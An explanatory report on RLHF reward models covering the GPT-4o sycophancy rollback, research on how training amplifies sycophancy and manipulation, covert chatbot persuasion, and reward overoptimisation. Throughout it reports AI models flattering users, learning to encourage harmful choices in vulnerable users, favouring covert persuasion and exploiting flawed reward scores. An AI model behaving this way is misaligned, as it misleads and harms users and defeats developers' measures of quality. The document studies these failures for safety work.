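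OpenAI is less certain about the cause than about the events. It believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, and says user feedback likely amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Its early assessment was that each change may have contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's account doesn't include a test of the same update without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell from it how much that signal contributed.

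OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to offer some updates to volunteers first, and to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

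### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Even without a thumbs signal, a reward model can score agreement more highly if annotators prefer it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace how this preference passes from annotators' comparisons to the trained model's behaviour. For prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, they divide the starting policy's responses into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

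1. **Comparisons.** Take every pair with one agreeing and one correcting response, and find the log-odds that annotators pick the agreeing one. The average over these pairs is the tilt towards agreement.
2. **Reward.** If the choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model scores agreeing responses higher on average by exactly this tilt.
3. **Training.** With a KL penalty of weight λ, training multiplies the odds of agreement by M(agree) / M(correct), where M is the average of e^(r/λ) over responses of that kind. Sycophancy on the prompt rises if and only if M(agree) is the larger.

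For example, suppose annotators pick the agreeing response 55% of the time, and responses of the same kind all get the same score. The tilt is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. With λ at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, so a policy that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training now agrees 27% of the time. With λ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds by 7.4, and the same policy agrees 65% of the time. The risk is much smaller for a policy that already gives the right answer almost every time. Even with λ at 0.1, a policy that started out agreeing once in 1,000 responses would agree only about 7 times in 1,000 after training.

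When training is very gentle, a positive tilt is enough to predict a rise in sycophancy. In harder training, the highest-scoring responses of each kind matter more than the averages. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is extremely fawning and wins 1% of the time. The log-odds average slightly below zero, so the reward model scores agreement lower on average, and a developer who checks only the average scores would expect agreement to fall. Yet training with λ at 0.5 doubles the odds of agreement, because the policy learns to agree tactfully.

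Shapira and colleagues measured the tilt toward agreement in three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In their prompts, a user asks a factual question and offers a wrong guess, or objects to a previous answer. One user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. This share was similar for all three reward models, despite their difference in size.

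One experiment used a reward model to pick the best of N responses from a different policy. As N grew, the chosen response was sycophantic more often on prompts with a tilt towards agreement and less often on the other prompts. The same reward model can therefore make a chatbot less sycophantic on some questions and more sycophantic on others, and an average over all questions may hide the increase.

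The measured tilt towards agreement may partly reflect style. The two kinds of response came from different instructions, and the test did not control for length or emotional tone, so a reward model could have favoured an encouraging manner rather than agreement itself. The test also used reward models' scores and did not directly measure how annotators choose.

Annotators might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response, since that person certainly holds the belief expressed in it. Users who give thumbs-up feedback are rating responses to their own prompts, so the conjecture fits OpenAI's account of GPT‑4o, but Shapira and colleagues don't test it.

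Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained policy as little as possible. The developer subtracts λ · ln(M(agree) / M(correct)) from the score of each agreeing response when this amount is positive. In the 55–45 example, the penalty is 0.2 points. The correction can't reduce sycophancy below its starting level. It also needs a program to detect agreement with a false belief, and a policy trained against this program may learn to agree in ways the program doesn't detect. They have not tested the correction in training.

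### Sycophancy since the rollback

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT‑5 was much less sycophantic than GPT‑4o. The *GPT-5 System Card*, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, reports that the main chat model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest version of GPT‑4o. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The comparison was with the GPT‑4o then in use, not with the withdrawn update.

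In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said that it judges success less by time spent or clicks than by whether users leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Returning is a better sign of benefit than a click, because a user who lost money on a business plan that ChatGPT overpraised might not come back. But a user who comes to depend on reassurance would return more often.

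In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests that cover emotional reliance, among other things. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted.

In *Adam Newgas's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, Newgas observes that after OpenAI reduced sycophancy, many users complained and asked for the old model back. Newgas suggests that a model's popularity may depend more on sycophancy than on quality, but also blames the complaints on a botched launch that left users with lower limits and weaker models. The complaints therefore don't measure how much users missed being flattered.

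*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides better evidence from an experiment that randomly gave some participants a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic than usual. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. The researchers also sent 60 standard messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no tendency for newer models to be more sycophantic. The paper suggests that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want. If so, training on approval wouldn't make chatbots endlessly more flattering, but it could still keep their flattery at a pleasant and somewhat misleading level.

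### Whether agreement leaves people worse off

Conlon and Schwardmann mainly asked whether sycophantic advice leads to more extreme decisions. Their 1,500 participants each faced 10 of 30 tasks, such as dividing money between investments or deciding how much to give to another person. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to their decision.

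The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. On tasks with a right answer, the chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it didn't drive them apart. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

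One explanation is that even slanted advice contains useful information, and users who expect the slant can allow for it. Infrequent AI users, who may be less aware of the slant, converged less. On this evidence, sycophantic advice can be better than no advice, though honest advice might be better still. The tasks were short and self-contained, and participants had little personal attachment to them, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone spends months discussing a marriage or a grand theory with the same chatbot.

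Some of the worst outcomes involve long, personal conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, such as by calling an idea the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The study's participants don't represent ordinary users, and the logs can't show whether the flattery caused the delusions. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 10% of the online discussions examined were positive about sycophancy or related behaviour. One user who worked in mental health defended ChatGPT's affirming approach, while another user blamed its sycophancy for a false conviction that a project would succeed.

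A chatbot could also have an excellent average approval rating while harming a few of its users. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated conversations with people who wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drug use. In one version, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and give the others sound advice. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed little change.

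The simulated vulnerable users were easy to recognise because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real users give weaker clues, though a chatbot that remembers past conversations may have many of them. Williams and colleagues also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation.

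### Whose preferences count when preferences change

If a chatbot can change what people want, its developer has to decide whether it should satisfy the preferences they had before the change or the ones they have afterwards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. She later tells it to ignore this and order fast food, so the assistant can respect only one of her two requests.

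The problem is harder when the AI system caused the change. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob initially values being shown it at −100. Once he believes in the conspiracies, he values it at +100. Suppose that showing him nothing is worth 0, and that the system shows him the content three times:

- By Bob's initial preferences, the total is −300, so the system should leave him alone.
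- By his preferences at each moment, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so the system should convert him.
- By his final preferences, the total is +300, so the case for converting him is even stronger.

The numbers can't show which answer is right. They could equally describe a reluctant student who comes to love mathematics, and many people would call that influence good teaching. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts, and find a weakness in each:

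| What counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's view at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Their final view | Ignores every earlier objection to the influence |
| Their initial view | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| The views they would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their views further |
| Their view at each moment, with all influence on preferences forbidden | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
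| Their view of the next step only | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One view that the developer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every view the person could come to hold | Often only doing nothing satisfies them all |

Using initial preferences doesn't always prevent influence, though it seems cautious. Carroll and colleagues imagine Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, but he then hates the life. The assistant keeps encouraging him because, by his original preferences, everything is going well.

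Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF for chatbots resembles the use of final preferences, because annotators judge a response after reading it. If the response has persuaded them of something, they judge it with their new opinion. When RLHF treats each response separately, it also resembles the rule that looks only one step ahead. Fitting a reward model once and then using it to train a chatbot for long conversations is closer to using initial preferences. The choice of rule is therefore often a side effect of how the developer set up training.

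Optimizing over a longer horizon discourages clickbait, because users eventually lose trust in a system that disappoints them, but it can also make slower influence worthwhile. Converting Bob is a net loss over one step, breaks even over two and is a net gain over three or more. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could reduce flattery that users come to regret, but it could also reward a chatbot for gradually changing what satisfies them.

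Carroll and colleagues don't think any formula will settle the matter. They point out that people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count, and hope that AI systems can reach similar compromises.

### How far a chatbot can move opinions

How urgent this problem is depends partly on how much chatbots can change people. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks to become familiar with it, then for an eight-week experiment on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view whenever the topic could come up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against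 their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, although the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. This rarity is only part of the explanation, since Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who received the covert argument because of the instructions shifted by only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert argument was also much shorter. Passages naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

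The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. In a separate test, they paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The shift in opinion was 0.17 standard deviations at first and had shrunk to 0.10 three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation faded at a similar rate, it would still be several times as large as the effect of eight weeks of covert argument.

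Covert argument also had a drawback for the chatbot's provider. People whose chatbot argued covertly were somewhat more likely to say it seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as other users did and sent about as many messages, so a developer who tracked only activity during the eight weeks could have missed the problem.

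These results suggest that a general-purpose chatbot won't change political opinions much through occasional remarks. They are less reassuring about subjects people discuss with it at length. A user who asks for advice about leaving a job is having the kind of focused conversation that moved opinions by 21 points, although people's views about their own lives may be harder to change than their views about basic income.

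The experiment also tested a fixed instruction to promote one side of an issue. A chatbot trained on approval has no such instruction, but any conversation gives it a chance to influence how satisfied the user feels. Velez and colleagues generated covert and openly persuasive replies to the same 437 opening messages, and scored them with a public reward model as a stand-in for users' preferences. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training a chatbot with that reward model would therefore favour covert persuasion over open persuasion, which users could recognise and resist.

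## Training a model to maximise an imperfect score

A reward model's scores contain errors, such as overrating long or flattering answers, before any chatbot trains on them. Training magnifies these errors because it shifts the chatbot towards the highest-scoring responses, which often score so high because the reward model overrates them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

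Sometimes the curse only means that quality improves less than the score does. If true quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better in true quality. Half the apparent gain is error, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average. Overoptimisation is worse, because training continues past the point at which a higher score means a better result. It can happen when the largest errors are in responses that annotators rarely saw.

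### A mistake too rare for a test to catch

Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb. The starting policy refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 and otherwise gives a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. A refusal is worth 0 and the harmful answer −5. The reward model scores refusals correctly but gives the harmful answer +5.

The reward model's error is 0.001 points when averaged over the starting policy's responses. Only about 1 in 5,000 random pairs compares the harmful answer with a refusal, so the mistake lowers comparison accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. A test with 5,000 pairs has a 37% chance of containing no such pair.

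Now let the developer use the score, either to pick the best of 16 responses or to train the policy with λ (the weight on the KL penalty) at 0.5:

| | Starting policy | Best of 16 | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful answers | 0.01% | 0.16% | 69% |
| Average score | 0.0005 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| Average true value | −0.0005 | −0.008 | −3.4 |
| Reward model's average error | 0.001 | 0.016 | 6.9 |

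Training raises the reward model's average error almost 7,000-fold, because the trained policy mostly writes the one response that the reward model misjudges.

### When a low test error guarantees a good policy

Lukas and five co-authors prove general results about this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025). They define error as the average distance between the learned and true rewards over the training data, divided by the true reward's range. Regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, on a scale from 0 (the best policy) to 1 (the worst). In the bomb example, the error is 0.0002 and the regret is 0.69.

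A data distribution is safe, in their sense, if every reward model whose error on it is at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. If every possible response has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough ε always makes the distribution safe. For a single prompt and no KL limit, their condition reduces to

ε < (probability of the rarest response in the data) × L / √2

and they show that it is at most √2 times stricter than necessary. To guarantee a regret below 0.1 in the example, the error would have to be below 0.000007. A real chatbot can write an enormous number of responses, most of them far rarer than 1 in 10,000, so no practical test could establish that the error is low enough.

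If the developer instead fixes the permitted error ε in advance, many realistic datasets are unsafe. When a bad policy's responses make up less than ε of the data, a reward model can grossly overrate them and still keep its error within ε. Sometimes no dataset is safe. Suppose ε is 1% and there are 100 styles of harmful answer, such as different languages and codes. At least one style must make up 1% of the data or less, and adding examples of that style reduces the share of the others.

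With a KL penalty, a small enough error guarantees that the trained policy will be better than the starting one, provided the starting policy can still be improved under the penalty. But Lukas and co-authors also prove that data from the starting policy are unsafe for standard RLHF if every prompt has a bad response that this policy is sufficiently unlikely to write. The penalty discourages the model from learning a rare response, but the data constrain that response's score so little that it can be high enough to outweigh the penalty.

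A hard cap on the KL divergence limits the damage however large the error is. In the example, raising the share of harmful answers to 69% requires a divergence of about 5.7, and a cap of 0.5 would hold the share to about 9%. However, if the cap applies to the average over all prompts, most of the permitted divergence could be concentrated on a few of them. Any cap also limits how far the policy can move towards good responses.

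These theorems show that a damaging reward model could pass the test, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce one. Lukas notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

### The classic measurements

At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those comparisons. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models, both by picking the best of n responses and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold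 model's scores for the policies' responses.

The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score's gain:

- best of n: d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

α describes the initial benefit, and β describes how quickly errors reduce it. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it later predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

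One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23. Out of 100, it scored a response about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Out of 30,000, the highest-scoring response was about a pothole, and the gold score recovered. The smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts.

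Larger reward models and more comparisons improved gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

The experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so it does not measure any harm that arises when annotators' choices differ from what is good for people, including goods that annotators cannot see.

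### How far newer evidence supports the curve

Later work found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in win rates. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimisation can begin during the first pass through the training data.

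Large models also exploit flaws in reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with 660 billion parameters. When the developers used a reward model for helpfulness, they saw the model being trained exploit it, and performance on complex reasoning got worse.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that true quality does not always rise and then fall. Khalaf and colleagues prove that the average true quality of the highest-scoring of n responses changes direction at most once as n grows. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

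Which of these happens depends largely on how common very large errors are. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work this out for true quality that has an upper and a lower limit:

| Errors in the score | True quality of the pick as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normally distributed | Keeps improving |
| Laplace distribution (large errors more common) | Improves, then levels off |
| Student's t distribution (large errors much more common) | Improves, then falls back towards that of a random response |
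| Normally distributed, but most variable for bad responses | Can end up worse than a random response |

A very high score may come from a very good response or from a very large error. If errors are normally distributed, huge ones are so rare that quality is the more likely explanation, but if they follow Student's t distribution, an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. This can be true even when the score ranks ordinary pairs well. In one simulation with t-distributed errors, quality fell as n grew, although the score ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

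Gui and colleagues also tested 13 existing reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions were all in code generation. Accuracy clearly rose and then fell in only one combination, peaking at the best of 2 and dropping 5.9 percentage points by the best of 32. In three others, choosing by score reduced accuracy from the start, and the best of 32 was 7.6 to 17.1 points less accurate than a random response.

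Overoptimisation therefore seems to be uncommon when a reward model ranks a few dozen responses to such tasks. The result is much weaker evidence about long training, because a pool of 32 responses will usually contain none of the responses that a policy writes once in 10,000 times. It is also weak evidence about tasks where nobody can check the answer.

### How much training the data can support

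More comparisons let a developer train harder before quality peaks, but not by much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain from a simple model in which the true values of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution:

gain in true value ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of those values, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With 100,000 comparisons and p at 0.01, the second term is 7.6, so allowing a divergence above 7.6 cannot raise the limit and may lead to overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would justify a divergence of 9.9 but raise the limit on the gain by only 14%.

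Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each reward model could achieve grew roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest reward models, log M fitted about as well, but M and its square root fitted far worse. Growth remained slow when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

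They selected or reweighted responses that the starting policy had already generated, without training a policy. Their figures for K can't be applied directly to reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues found uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to achieve the same effect.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Accuracy tests count how many pairs of responses a reward model puts in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training also depends on how far apart the scores are. If all the policy's likely responses get nearly the same score, each training update is tiny, even when the order is perfect. The paper proves a lower limit on the time needed for any given improvement. This limit grows as the variance of the scores shrinks, becoming ten times as high when the variance falls by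 a factor of 1,000.

They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as the truth. Some reward models learned from the policy's own responses and others from responses in an existing dataset. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model by keeping the true order and squeezing the scores together. Three of the models they compared were:

| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
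|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned from the dataset's responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True order, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. Across runs, the true improvement after one pass through the prompts correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The negative correlation is partly due to including a model designed to improve the policy slowly, and does not mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

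A reward model's accuracy matters more as training continues. For the first two passes, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward, but with longer training such models stopped improving the policy sooner and could start to make it worse. Models that were accurate on the dataset's responses but not on the policy's trained the policy poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation, so a developer who relied on a public test might well choose the wrong model. The best reward model also varied between policies, because one that clearly separates one policy's likely responses may give another's nearly equal scores.

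For best-of-n selection, by contrast, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### Ranking a few responses versus long training

Ranking is also much more tolerant of rare mistakes. Suppose, as in the bomb example, that a reward model scores one kind of harmful answer 5 points above everything else, and the developer wants such answers to stay below 1% of what users see. They must then be this rare in the starting policy:

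| Use of the score | Highest tolerable starting share |
|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Best of 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Training with λ at 0.5 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| Training with λ at 0.25 | 1 in 48 billion |

A tester can feasibly read the 4,800 or so responses needed for a 95% chance of seeing an answer that occurs once in 1,600 responses. For an answer that occurs once in 2.2 million, the tester would have to read about 6.6 million.

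Training has advantages that may justify the risk. A trained policy generates only one response per prompt, instead of the n that best-of-n selection needs. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n selection.

### Limiting and stopping the training

The KL penalty is the standard protection, but Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given divergence from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with and without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty can keep a policy from passing the point where the gold score peaks, but it doesn't make the imperfect score safer to maximise.

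Stopping at the right time requires some measure of true quality, because the reward score keeps rising after true quality peaks. Tests that measure approval again, like the A/B test of the GPT‑4o update, can miss the peak for the same reason. Under the theorem for best-of-n selection, quality changes direction at most once, so the search for the best n can stop once quality starts to fall after a rise.

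Gui and colleagues tested such a limit by using half of the prompts to decide whether each combination of task and reward model needed an n below 32, and the other half to measure the effect. The limits raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points on the six where high scores were misleading. A softer rule, which favours higher-ranked responses without always taking the top one, did almost as well, with gains of 0.68 and 9.2 points. These gains were measured on tasks with checkable answers, and setting the limits requires correct answers to at least some of the prompts.

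### Collecting new comparisons during training

Fresh comparisons address the cause of the problem because they use responses that the policy now writes. In the bomb example, 43% of random pairs from the trained policy would contain one harmful answer and one refusal. Annotators would see the mistake immediately, although other rare styles might still be overrated.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of training a new reward model for each round of optimisation. If the developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds instead of one, the gold score should rise by β · d · log k. Going from one round to four would raise it twice as much as going from four to eight.

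*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF, using a gold model of 7 billion parameters in place of annotators. Training against the first round's reward model pushed the gold score below zero when the policy moved far from its starting point (beyond a KL divergence of about 200), but the score stayed positive with later reward models. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for a large chatbot.

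The details of the procedure made a large difference. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was the most reliable approach, although it discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had overoptimised, even with a better reward model, which is a reason to err on the side of stopping early.

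### Using several scores, or a different one

A developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Wolf and colleagues averaged the scores of the reward models from successive rounds, and found no significant gain over using the latest one alone. When the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, averaging the scores and using the lowest score both worked considerably better, and came close to the results from pooling all the comparisons. Neither method helps with a mistake that all the models share, which is a real risk if they are built from the same language model and inherit its biases.

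Another approach is to penalise unusual responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When the prediction is poor, the response is probably unlike anything in the data, so the method subtracts a penalty from its score. In the paper's experiments, ordinary best-of-n selection improved and then got worse as n grew, while selection with the penalty kept improving. If the penalty is too large, it will also rule out responses that are unusual because they are very good.

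DeepSeek avoided using a learned score in the reinforcement learning stage devoted to reasoning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), the company based the reward in that stage only on rules, such as whether the answer was correct and in the right format. In a later stage, it added preference scores for helpfulness and safety and kept the rules for reasoning tasks. This approach is only possible where a program can check the result.

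## Testing for failures before and after release

When no program can check a chatbot's answers, the developer has to test the reward model, then the chatbot trained with it, and finally how the chatbot affects users. The early tests are quick because they need only a reward model and some text. The later tests take longer but come closer to measuring what the developer cares about.

### Accuracy on questions with a right answer

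Most developers start with a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with responses already labeled right or wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished requests from chatbot users. Most prompts have one right response and three wrong ones. The reward model passes if it scores the right one highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

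The prompts cover factual accuracy, maths, safety, staying on topic and following exact instructions, such as answering without the letter u. A sixth category has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these questions, a good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives right answers, such as red and green, similar scores. The top reward model in the published results averaged 84.1%, with 96.7% on safety but 66.3% on following exact instructions.

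Malik and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from the same chatbot on seven other tests, including maths, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the picks was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide to how well a reward model ranks responses.

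Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's benchmark score was a poor guide to how well it would work in training. They trained the same chatbot against 17 reward models. Very low scores were a rough sign of poor results, but suitable reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots. Some of the highest scorers did worse because they came from a different starting model than the chatbot or had learned from different kinds of prompt. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of the model itself.

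In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two language-model judges that scored 87.9% and 88.5% on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2. They used each judge to train a copy of the same chatbot. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate tests of maths, coding and conversation, the chatbot trained with the higher-scoring judge got much worse while the other kept improving.

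The two judges differed more in their reasons. In one of the paper's examples, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and a judge correctly prefers the comforting reply, but only because it has bullet points. A chatbot trained on such judgements can learn to add bullet points instead of comfort. The judge that trained the worse chatbot gave an unsound reason for 36.7% of its correct picks, compared with 20.1% for the other. Across all the judges that Lai and colleagues used for training, the chatbots' later performance correlated at 0.92 with the share of picks that were correct for a sound reason, but at only 0.38 with accuracy on RewardBench 2.

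That second figure comes from only a handful of judges, including some that the researchers had trained to give sound reasons. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and graded the judges against them. It was also tested as a judge and had the lowest rate of unsound reasons, 1.7%, possibly in part because it was grading itself against its own reasons. The method also can't test an ordinary reward model, which outputs a number and no reasons.

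Ordinary reward models can have the same problem. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model with a higher benchmark score did not necessarily lead to a better chatbot, and that how easily training could exploit the reward model mattered more. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making responses longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. A short trial run with the developer's own chatbot would reveal this kind of failure if somebody tracked length and read the responses as well as watching the reward.

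### Requests that call for different answers

A benchmark with one right answer per prompt can't show whether a reward model adapts to what a particular user wants. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, test this with 1,097 items, which they built in four steps:

1. They took an existing prompt, such as a question about what armed robbery means.
2. Language models wrote four responses in clearly different styles, varying in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure.
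3. For each response, a language model wrote a new prompt that made it the best choice. A request for a precise legal definition suited a terse, formal response, and a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers suited a long, casual one.
4. Language models reworded each new prompt twice, giving 12 prompts for every four responses.

None of the 24 models tested did well. The highest accuracy was 70% at picking the better of two, where guessing gets 50%, and 49% at picking the best of four, where guessing gets 25%.

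Zhou and Li also measured how often a model ranked all four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt. The reward model with the best pairwise accuracy did so 58% of the time. A much larger language model, with 235 billion parameters, was about as accurate when asked to rank the responses, but kept the same order only 16% of the time.

Consistency is only useful alongside accuracy. A reward model that ignored the request and always ranked longer responses higher would be 100% consistent, but it would be right on only 50% of pairs and 25% of the time when picking the best of four responses. One of the most consistent models in the study was 59% consistent but right on only 55% of pairs.

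The benchmark states the user's preference in the prompt, so it doesn't test what happens when users don't state their preferences. It also covers only style, not values. Language models wrote all the responses and most of the prompts. Zhou and Li did not check whether training with a higher-scoring reward model produces a better chatbot.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) includes such a check for a benchmark of personal preferences. The benchmark's ranking of reward models correlated at 0.26 with their ranking when they picked the best of several responses, and at 0.37 with their ranking after training. Two other benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. The reported values are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the comparison used only six reward models. With six models, even a correlation of 0.8 could plausibly be due to chance, so these results give little reason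 to trust any of the three benchmarks.

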